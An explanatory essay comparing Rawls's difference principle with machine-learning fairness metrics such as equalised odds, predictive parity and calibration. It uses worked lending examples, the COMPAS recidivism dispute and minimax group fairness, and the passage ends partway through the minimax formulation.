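# Rawls's Difference Principle and Machine Learning Fairness Metrics

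## Rawls's two principles and the standard fairness metrics

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued for the difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Fairness metrics, which come from computer science, are statistical tests for machine learning systems, programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Most of these tests check whether some figure, such as the rate of a certain kind of mistake, is equal between groups of people.

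Lenders, employers and courts use machine learning predictions when they decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. These decisions affect income and opportunity, which Rawls wrote about, and people who work on fair machine learning have turned to him for guidance. They share some of his vocabulary but do not always use the words in the same sense.

### How Rawls sets up the choice of principles

Rawls limits his theory to the basic structure of society, by which he means the constitution and the principal economic and social arrangements, taken together as one scheme. His examples include competitive markets, the legal protection of freedom of thought, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the courts and the laws of contract also belong to it, but religion does not, because a society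 can last without religious institutions but not without some rules of property or some way to settle disputes. Rawls starts with the basic structure because it shapes people's prospects from birth, and nobody chooses the society they grow up in.

Rawls uses a thought experiment, the original position, to find the right principles for these institutions. In it, people choose, once and for all, the principles that will govern their society. They are rational, want to advance their own aims, and take no interest in one another's. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, so nobody knows their own class, social status, intelligence or strength, or what they want out of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still know the broad facts of psychology, economics, biology and other sciences, and they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical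 tradition.

The veil of ignorance prevents people from tailoring principles to their own case. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might propose counting welfare taxes as unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, neither could tell which proposal would favor him. The original position is hypothetical. Rawls uses it to gather the conditions that most people already accept for a fair agreement, and to work out which principles follow from them.

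People who do not know their own aims cannot judge a society by how well it would serve those aims, so they need another measure. Rawls uses primary goods, which are things that any rational person presumably wants, whatever their plans. The social primary goods, which society distributes, are rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls calls health and intelligence natural primary goods because institutions influence them but do not directly control them. He measures how well off people in a social position are by an index of the social primary goods they can expect to have. The index does not include happiness or what people manage to do with their share.

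### The two principles and their order

Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose two principles. He revised their wording several times in the book, and *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2014), a handout for a Pomona College philosophy course, reproduces his final statement.

Rawls's first principle gives everyone "an equal right to the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that others can enjoy on the same terms. His second principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. They must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", which is the difference principle, and they must be "attached to offices and positions open to all" under fair equality of opportunity. Rawls adds a proviso about how much each generation should save for the next.

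Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, freedom from assault, the right to personal property, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. He leaves out the right to own means of production and the unrestricted freedom of contract that defenders of laissez-faire want, so governments may regulate both without violating the first principle.

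Fair equality of opportunity requires more than an absence of legal barriers. Two children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, even if one of them grows up in a poor family. Rawls thinks this requires limits on very large accumulations of wealth and schools that even out class differences. He doubts that any society can fully achieve it as long as families exist, because upbringing affects how talents develop and even how hard people try.

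Rawls ranks these requirements in a lexical order, a term he takes from dictionaries. In a dictionary, the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Similarly, a principle lower in Rawls's order counts only once society has fully met the ones above it. Liberty comes first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle, even though his final statement lists the difference principle ahead of fair opportunity. Economic efficiency and the sum of advantages rank below all of these. For example, a government may not take away some people's right to vote in exchange for faster growth, even if the poorest would receive most of the money. Rawls writes that basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". He concedes that the ranking looks extreme at first sight and calls it an approximation that will surely fail in some circumstances.

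### What the difference principle selects

Rawls illustrates the difference principle with two social classes. People who start out in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than people who start out as unskilled workers. According to Rawls, that inequality is justified only if reducing it would leave the workers worse off. This could happen if, for instance, the prospect of high rewards leads entrepreneurs to innovate in ways that eventually raise wages. Rawls leaves open how far real economies work like this.

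Suppose, for example, that the two classes are equal in size and the society can choose among four arrangements that all respect the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The table gives each class's prospects on an index of primary goods.

| Arrangement | Unskilled workers | Entrepreneurs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Small incentives | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Larger incentives | 14 | 20 | 34 |
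| Largest incentives | 13 | 40 | 53 |

The difference principle selects the larger incentives because they give the workers 14 points, which is the most they can get and four more than they would have under equal shares. The largest incentives produce by far the highest sum, and a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would choose them if the index measured well-being. Rawls would call that arrangement unjust, since lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would improve those of the workers. Small incentives are a milder failure because the entrepreneurs' advantage helps the workers, although the society could do still better for them.

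This reasoning does not depend on the size of the gap between the classes, which is six points under the arrangement that the difference principle selects and zero under equal shares. It requires knowing only which position is lowest and which arrangement people in that position would prefer.

The least advantaged are a social group, not the single unluckiest person. Rawls considers what a representative person in each social position can expect from life. He suggests two rough ways to define the lowest group: everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. A worker who loses everything in a fire may be much worse off than the representative worker under all four arrangements, but this would not change the choice among them. Rawls also says that his principles do not cover someone deciding how to share particular goods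 among needy people he knows. He regards that as a different problem from designing a society, and warns that intuitions about one may be a poor guide to the other.

### Maximin and leximin

Many writers call the difference principle "maximin". Rawls avoided the name because it already referred to a rule for decisions under uncertainty, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He explains this rule with a table of gains and losses for someone who must make one of three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances will arise.

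| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst outcome is a loss of $700 for the first decision, a loss of $800 for the second and a gain of $500 for the third, so the maximin rule selects the third decision. The rule does not depend on how likely each circumstance is. If the third circumstance were almost certain, the second decision would probably bring in $1,400 and the third only $800, but maximin would still select the third decision.

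Maximin is a rule for one person choosing under uncertainty, while the difference principle is a standard for several groups in the same society and applies even when everyone knows which group they belong to. Rawls worried that calling both "maximin" would suggest that his principle depends on extreme risk aversion. The two are still connected in his theory, because he thought the original position resembles the unusual situations in which maximin is sensible, though critics have disputed this.

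Leximin, short for lexical maximin, breaks ties between arrangements that leave the worst-off class equally well off. Suppose three classes would get 10, 12 and 30 under one arrangement and 10, 15 and 25 under another. The simple form of the difference principle does not settle the matter, because the worst-off get 10 either way. Under leximin, the second arrangement is better because the next worst-off class gets 15 instead of 12. If that class tied too, the comparison would move up to the next one. Rawls calls this the lexical difference principle, but he expected that real societies would hardly ever need it. He thought that where a change would bring large gains to people higher up, there would surely be some way to improve the position of the people at the bottom too.

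### Five fairness metrics

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines several of the standard metrics and uses lending as one of its examples. In a slightly adapted version of its notation, Y = 1 stands for an applicant who would repay a loan and Y = 0 for one who would default. Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the application, based on a program's prediction, and Ŷ = 0 means that the lender rejects it. G is the applicant's group, A or B. The expression Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is then the probability of approval given membership of group A, or the share of applicants in group A that the lender approves.

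Statistical parity, which Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the applicants would repay. A looser version, based on an "80% rule" from the legal literature, is violated only when one group's approval rate is no more than 80% of the other's.

For equal opportunity, only the applicants who would repay matter. The lender must approve the same share of them in each group:

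Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Statisticians call this share the true positive rate. Equalised odds includes the same condition and adds a second one for the applicants who would default. The share of them that the lender mistakenly approves, the false positive rate, must also be equal:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Predictive parity reverses the direction of the comparison. It starts from the lender's decision and concerns what happens afterwards. Of the people whom the lender approves, the same share must repay in each group:

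Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Many programs produce a score between 0 and 1 before anyone makes a yes-or-no decision. Calibration is a condition on these scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a definition by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who considers it the only statistical measure in this family that fairness requires. If R is the score, then for every value r:

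Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r

Of the applicants with a score of 0.7, in other words, 70% should repay, whichever group they belong to.

A lender who never makes a mistake approves everyone who would repay and no one else. This lender satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, but violates statistical parity if a larger share of one group would repay, because the approval rates then differ.

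The metric called equal opportunity is easy to confuse with Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. A lender can satisfy the metric while taking applicants as they are when they apply. If poor schooling has left fewer people in group B able to repay, the metric does not require the lender to do anything about it. Fair equality of opportunity concerns that schooling. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, makes a related distinction between narrow and broad views of equal opportunity. On the narrow view, decision-makers should treat people similarly if they are similar at present. On the broad view, society as a whole should allow people of similar ability and ambition to achieve similar success. The chapter presents Rawls as the best-known defender of the broad view.

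### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 200 would. The lender's program has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approvals among them | 400 | 160 |
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 800 |
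| Approvals among them | 100 | 160 |
| Total approvals | 500 | 320 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |

Equalised odds holds, and so does equal opportunity, meaning that a reliable applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group. Accuracy is also 0.8 in both groups. The lender correctly approves 400 people and correctly rejects 400 in group A, and correctly approves 160 and correctly rejects 640 in group B. However, 80% of borrowers from group A repay, compared with only 50% of those from group B, so predictive parity fails by 30 percentage points. Statistical parity fails too, with approval rates of 50% and 32%. Their ratio is 0.64, below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8.

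The reason is that group B contains four people who would default for every one who would repay. Even a low rate of mistaken approvals therefore produces as many bad loans as good ones. If p is the share of a group that would repay, the share of approved applicants who repay is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

which comes to 0.8 when p is 0.5 and to 0.5 when p is 0.2. As long as the lender approves some people who will default, equal error rates combined with unequal repayment rates will always produce a gap like this. Calibration runs into the same difficulty. If the lender treated approval as a score and attached one repayment probability to it, that probability would be wrong for at least one of the groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the general proofs of this conflict to two papers from 2016.

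Nothing in the table shows how well off anyone is. Hardt and colleagues call their metrics "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of the outcome, the prediction and the group. A loan that keeps a family in its home counts the same as a loan for a holiday. The metrics are also symmetrical. Swapping the group labels A and B would not change the result of any test, so none identifies a least advantaged group.

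Suppose group B is the poorer one, and the lender could switch to a second program that would approve 450 of the 500 reliable applicants in group A and 170 of the 200 in group B, with mistaken approvals unchanged. The true positive rates would be 0.9 and 0.85, so equal opportunity and equalised odds would both fail. But ten more people in group B who can repay would get a loan. Someone who judges by a parity metric compares the two groups under each program, and so prefers the first. Someone who reasons in the manner of the difference principle would prefer the second because group B does better under it than under the first, at least if access to credit is a fair sign of how well people are doing.

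Rawls was writing about life prospects under whole systems of institutions, and a lender's approval rule is much narrower in scope. It is therefore an open question whether his difference principle can guide the people who build such rules and, if it can, whether they still have a reason to equalize metrics across groups.

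## The case for equal error rates between groups

Whether error rates should be equal between groups became a public question in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that American courts use, of racial bias. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, without using race as an input. Officials in many states and localities consult it on bail, sentencing and parole.

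### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated any score above 4, the top of COMPAS's "low" band, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is therefore someone who scored above 4 but whom the police did not arrest again in that time. A positive prediction can mean jail for a defendant, unlike in lending, where it favors the applicant.

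| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Among those who went on to reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

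*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity. The last row of the table roughly supports this, since a higher score meant a similar chance of a new arrest for both groups. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated by race. Both sides could therefore support their case with the same data.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Some critics also thought a cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cutoff too.

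A harder problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) points out that US police are more likely to arrest black people than white people who reoffend to the same extent. Every figure in the table therefore reflects policing as well as behavior, and equal error rates for arrests would not guarantee equal error rates for crimes.

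### Why people who are alike should face the same risk

The argument for equal error rates can start from two defendants, one black and one white, neither of whom will reoffend. They are alike in the one respect the court wants to know about. If 45% of such people in the first defendant's group get the wrong label, compared with 23% in the second's, someone should be able to justify the difference, and nothing that either defendant will do justifies it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains the standard's appeal in the same way, saying that when it is not met, the people in the higher-scoring group who will not reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

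Chouldechova shows how a wrong label becomes a burden. She imagines a simple policy under which defendants with high scores receive the longest penalty that the guidelines allow, t_max, and everyone else receives the shortest, t_min. Among people who will not reoffend, the average black defendant's penalty then exceeds the average white defendant's by

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of black defendants − FPR of white defendants)

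where FPR is the false positive rate. If a high score meant 100 extra days in custody, the rates in the table would give black defendants who never reoffend about 21 more days than their white counterparts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes another reason to worry about such differences, from the philosopher David Gray Grant. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes. For instance, living in a poor neighborhood predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans. A poor person who will do neither has trouble proving it, because the available evidence makes them look like their neighbors. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

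The case for equal error rates depends on what officials do with the scores. If they used COMPAS to decide who gets job training or drug treatment, a higher false positive rate among black defendants would mean that more of them got help they did not strictly need, and they would have less reason to complain. The case is strongest where a mistake deprives someone of a loan, a job or, in bail decisions, their liberty.

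### Why the two standards conflict

It would be convenient if a tool could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. Chouldechova shows why it usually cannot, using an identity that follows from the definitions. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that will reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a positive prediction who do reoffend. In a group of N people there are p(1 − FNR)N true positives and (1 − p)FPR·N false positives. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of wrong to right positive predictions, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

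FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a PPV of 1, which means that the tool never makes a false positive.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. The first factor, the odds of a new arrest, is therefore 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had achieved equal predictive values and false negative rates, its false positive rate would still have been about 63% higher for black defendants.

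The identity also works for the lender in the earlier example, where a positive prediction means approval and p is the share of applicants who would repay. The lender approves 80% of the reliable applicants in both groups. In group A, p is 0.5 and PPV is 0.8, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B, p is 0.2 and PPV is 0.5, so the rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the lender wanted 80% of borrowers in group B to repay as well, while still approving 80% of the reliable applicants, the false positive rate in group B would have to fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, a quarter of the rate in group A. Keeping it at 0.2 with that repayment rate would require approving 320% of the reliable applicants in group B, which is impossible.

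Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, and for two "balance" conditions: people who will repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who will default. Calibrated scores add up, in each group, to the number of people who will repay. If x is the average score of those who will default and y is the average score of those who will repay, the lender's two groups give

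Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have described the same line, and many solutions would have been possible. Whatever method produces the scores, they can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

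Neither proof settles which standard to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the principle of treating like cases alike supports both. ProPublica compares people who will behave alike, and Northpointe compares people with the same score. A judge knows the score but not the future behavior when making the decision, which supports Northpointe's comparison. However, whether a mistake harms someone depends on how they would have behaved, which supports ProPublica's.

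Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks this choice is a sign of pursuing the wrong reform. He would rather reduce the social hierarchies that make base rates differ, and lower the stakes of the decisions that make those hierarchies worse. In the two formulas above, this means bringing the values of p closer together and shrinking the gap between t_max and t_min. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much about what happens to people from the statistical properties of algorithms. Both seem right that a court has more options than choosing a metric. But a judge deciding bail today cannot wait for base rates to converge, and in the meantime some group will have the worse error rate.

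### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, objects more directly to equal error rates. He lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate all of them except calibration, even when base rates are equal. If he is right, the incompatibility results are less of a dilemma than they seem, because most of the conflicting criteria are not requirements of fairness.

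In his example, people in two rooms each flip a coin with a known probability of landing heads. A predictor uses that probability as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Each room holds 100 people. In room A, 50 people have coins with a 0.9 chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 0.1 chance. In room B, 60 people have coins with a 0.7 chance and 40 have coins with a 0.2 chance. The expected number of heads is 50 in each room.

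| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of heads | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 16% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 90% | 70% |
| Correct overall | 90% | 74% |

The predictor here violates equalised odds, statistical parity and predictive parity. Yet it uses the best available information, ignores which room people are in, and would give the same score to anyone with the same coin, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. Equalising both error rates would require deliberately making the predictions for room A worse.

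Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and his conclusion concerns only predictions, not the decisions people base on them. Chouldechova's argument about penalties concerns decisions, so it could hold even if Hedden is right about predictions.

One reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that people are not coins. A coin's probability belongs to that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble them on paper, and someone chose which records to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. They argue that if a model works less well for a group because of past injustice against it, we have a reason to care that would not exist in every logically possible world. That reason is absent from Hedden's example, because the people in room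 B have no such history.

Under these replies, equal error rates are not a universal requirement, but Hedden's example gives no reason to ignore them in a courtroom. A defender of parity still has to show, case by case, that an inequality in errors comes from something objectionable, such as past injustice or missing data, and not merely from some people being harder to predict.

### Equal rates and equal chances

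Another objection concerns the principle that people who are alike should face the same risk. Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to ground that principle in the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On Holm's reading, the rival parity metrics share this conception of fairness but differ on what gives someone a claim. Supporters of equal opportunity in lending, for example, could say that an applicant has a claim to a loan because they would repay it.

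Castro and Loi (2023) reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle, in this setting, requires equal chances for individuals, whereas the metrics only constrain ratios in a population. The lender approves 80% of reliable applicants in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. But suppose its program approves every reliable applicant who owns a home and rejects every reliable applicant who rents. Reliable homeowners are then certain to get a loan and reliable tenants are certain not to, although their claims are equally strong.

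This is a serious problem for the argument about the two defendants. A false positive rate of 45% for black defendants is an average over people whose individual chances may be anywhere between 0 and 100%, not the risk that each of them runs. Equalizing the average may therefore leave the individual chances as unequal as before. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro later tried to defend Holm's idea that Broome's theory can help with fair machine learning, while accepting that Holm's application of it appears to be "fatally flawed".

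A defender of equal error rates can fall back on the weaker claim that members of one group should not face a higher average risk of being wronged than members of another. This claim does not protect the reliable tenants, but it still gives grounds to condemn a court whose honest mistakes fall twice as often on black defendants. It also fits the complaints people made about COMPAS.

### Doubts about calibration

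If fairness does not require calibration either, the incompatibility results are a much weaker objection to parity, since a court could give up calibration and keep equal error rates. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024) gives a hiring example in which past sexism has left more men than women qualified for a job. If an employer gives identical applications identical grades, a man with a given grade is more likely to be qualified than a woman with the same grade, so the grades are not calibrated. To calibrate them, the employer would have to grade women more harshly than men for the same application. Many people, including Lippert-Rasmussen, see no reason of fairness to do this.

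He puts the difficulty as a set of three claims that cannot all be true:

- A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in job markets.
- Job markets and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

He is confident that we should judge algorithms and ordinary hiring by the same standards, but less sure which claim to reject. He leans toward allowing violations of calibration in some cases where base rates differ. This does not establish that equal error rates are the right standard, and he says that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates is.

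Calibrated scores may also not mean the same thing for everyone, as supporters of calibration say they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu (2025) objects that a score can be calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, but cannot be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. A score of 7 might mean a 60% risk for both black and white defendants but a much lower risk for defendants over 50 with steady jobs.

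However, giving up calibration has a practical drawback. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a judge knows the same score means a higher risk in one group, the judge has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. If a court dropped calibration to equalize error rates, its judges might quietly undo the correction.

### Separating fair predictions from just allocations

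The debate so far has been about which metric fairness requires, with little reference to how well off anyone is. Kuppler and colleagues think this is right. They divide a decision into a prediction step, in which a program estimates something unknown, and a decision step, in which an institution uses the estimate to allocate a good. They judge predictions by their fairness and allocation rules by their justice. For example, a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a defensible principle of desert but still be unfair because its program underestimates how often women repay. In their view, "there is no conflict between fairness and justice".

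This would let parity and Rawls coexist in different roles. Kuppler and colleagues do not use Rawls for the second role, though, because they regard his theory as one of global justice, about the design of a whole society. For lenders and courts, they discuss four narrower principles: equality, desert, need and efficiency. Someone could still add a local version of the difference principle to that list.

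For the prediction step they propose error fairness, which requires a program's errors to be statistically independent of every feature of the people it assesses, observed or not. This standard covers more than protected groups, so a program that made systematically larger errors about left-handed people would also be unfair. They admit that the standard may be impossible to meet perfectly and offer it as an aspiration.

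The requirement that errors be independent of an applicant's features is even harder to meet than they suggest. If the program correctly gives an applicant a 0.7 chance of repaying, her score will turn out to be 0.3 too low if she repays and 0.7 too high if she defaults. For an applicant with a correct score of 0.2, the possible errors are 0.8 too low and 0.2 too high. The errors therefore depend on the applicant's features even when the scores are correct. They are fully independent of features only if prediction is perfect, or if everyone has the same chance of repaying and gets the same score. These cases closely resemble the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

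The main test Kuppler and colleagues suggest is more forgiving, using a regression to check how much of the variation in errors the observed features explain. A well-calibrated program can pass because its errors average out to zero for people with any given set of features, even if its false positive rates differ greatly between two groups. They also mention mutual information, which detects any kind of statistical dependence, and almost every imperfect program would fail a test based on it. Choosing between these two ways of measuring error fairness is thus another form of the old choice between calibration and equal error rates.

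The separation also fails to keep considerations of advantage out of the prediction step. In the earlier example, the lender's second program approves ten additional reliable applicants in the poorer group B, but its true positive rates are unequal. Under both programs, the lender approves everyone predicted to repay, so only the predictions differ. If fairness alone governs predictions, and fairness means equal error rates, the lender must keep the first program, and ten reliable applicants in group B go without loans. Equal error rates therefore still conflict with the difference principle within the prediction step.

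### Metrics as tests for biased deviations

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a different way to combine theories of justice with fairness metrics. A theory of justice describes an ideal distribution of benefits and harms. No real system achieves it, so some people will get less than they should. The paper argues that fairness metrics measure whether deviations from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and do not describe the ideal itself.

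Their example for maximin shows why someone who cares about the worst-off might want such a test. Six people of roughly equal talent and motivation earn the following hourly wages in euros. The first letter of each name gives the person's group, A or B, and group B is marginalized.

| Wage | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | Anna | Berta | Anton | Basti | Adriana | Barbara |
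| Second distribution | Berta | Basti | Barbara | Anna | Anton | Adriana |

Both distributions contain the same list of wages, so neither maximin, which compares only the lowest wages, nor leximin can distinguish them. Yet in the second distribution every member of group B earns less than every member of group A. Hertweck and colleagues think that a supporter of maximin who also cares about structural injustice should prefer the first. Rawls would have his own reason to agree, since the second seems to violate fair equality of opportunity.

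This is probably the most promising defense of group metrics for a follower of Rawls. It also meets Castro and Loi's objection, since it treats a group rate as a sign of a pattern rather than as anyone's individual chance. But it changes which metric to use. Equal error rates fit an ideal in which equally deserving people get the same outcome. If the ideal is maximin, Hertweck and colleagues suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% of each group fare equally well. ProPublica's comparison tests neither. Hertweck and colleagues add that a society might reasonably ask only that every group reach some minimum, in which case equality between groups would not be required.

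Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that the fairness criterion and maximin can disagree. Suppose the worst-off 5% of each group fare equally well in one distribution, but unequally in another where the worst-off people overall are better off. The fairness criterion favors the first and maximin favors the second. They call how to balance the two a moral question. One option is to treat the fairness criterion as a constraint and then choose the distribution that best fits the theory of justice. They note that Rawls does something similar when he puts fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle.

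That ordering would give the lender a Rawlsian reason to choose the first program, with its equal true positive rates, over the second only if equal true positive rates were a good test of fair equality of opportunity. They are not, because they ignore the schooling applicants had before they applied.

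## The case for minimising the error of the worst-served group

Engineers who want a model to follow the difference principle often give up parity and apply maximin to the model's errors. They train it to make the highest error of any group as low as possible, which researchers call minimax group fairness. One group may then have a higher error than another, as long as no available model would lower the highest error. The name changes from maximin to minimax because maximising the lowest accuracy is the same as minimising the highest error.

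The simplest argument for minimising the worst-served group's error uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People who will be subject to a model's predictions but do not know their group have a reason to limit how often the model can be wrong about any group. They have no similar reason to want a small gap in error rates between groups, because that gap can shrink when the model gets worse for one group without getting better for any other.

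### From the smallest gap to the highest minimum

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, show that a parity metric and a maximin metric can have almost everything in common. To build either one, someone has to decide:

- how much each decision benefits or harms the person it concerns
- which groups to compare
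- which members of those groups have an equal claim to the benefit
- what pattern the benefits should follow across the groups

Parity and maximin differ only in the pattern. In the paper's lending example, a borrower who repays gains 10 points of benefit and one who defaults loses 5. Someone who would have repaid loses 1 point if the bank rejects them, and someone who would have defaulted loses nothing. The example compares women with men and assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit. If TPR is a group's true positive rate, the average benefit to these people is

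10 × TPR − 1 × (1 − TPR) = 11 × TPR − 1

A parity metric ranks programs by how small the gap is between the two groups' averages, which amounts to equal opportunity, while a maximin metric ranks them by how high the lower average is. The lender described earlier could choose a program with true positive rates of 0.8 in both groups or one with rates of 0.9 in group A and 0.85 in group B. The first program ranks higher on parity because it has no gap, but the second ranks higher on maximin because its lower rate is 0.85 rather than 0.8.

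| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit, group A | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Average benefit, group B | 7.8 | 8.35 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 7.8 | 8.35 |

A companion paper, *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), extends this to the other standard metrics. Under statistical parity, for example, every approval counts as equally good and everyone has an equal claim, while under predictive parity only the people whom the lender approves have a claim. Each metric therefore has a maximin counterpart, which keeps the same benefits and claims but replaces equality between groups with making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

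The framework also lets people measure consequences instead of decisions. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives the example of a cancer drug with serious side effects. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient who develops side effects loses 0.8, and a patient cured without side effects loses none. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding the side effects, and minority patients tend to have worse chances. If a hospital already treats everyone above 50%, statistical parity would require it to treat more minority patients below that line. A patient with a 30% chance would expect to lose 0.56 years with the drug and 0.4 without it, so applying maximin to these outcomes gives the hospital no reason to treat that patient.

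Maximin can also be too demanding. The lender could bring the true positive rate to 1 in both groups by approving everyone. Hertweck and colleagues therefore weigh the maximin score against the bank's profit. In their test on data about German loan applicants, they assumed 10% interest and the loss of the whole loan on default, so a loan is expected to make money only if the chance of repayment is above about 91%. The rule with the highest score gave a loan to everyone who would repay, but it lost money, as did most of the rules that offered the best available trade-offs between score and profit. A few rules were profitable and still gave a high average benefit to both the women and the men who would repay. Hertweck and colleagues leave it to the bank and representatives of its applicants to decide how much profit the bank should give up.

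### Why no group does worse than under equal errors

Most work on minimax group fairness does without a table of benefits and measures how well off a group is by the model's error on it. If εₖ(h) is the error of model h on group k, the aim is to find

h* = argmin over h of maxₖ εₖ(h)

which means the model whose highest group error is lowest.

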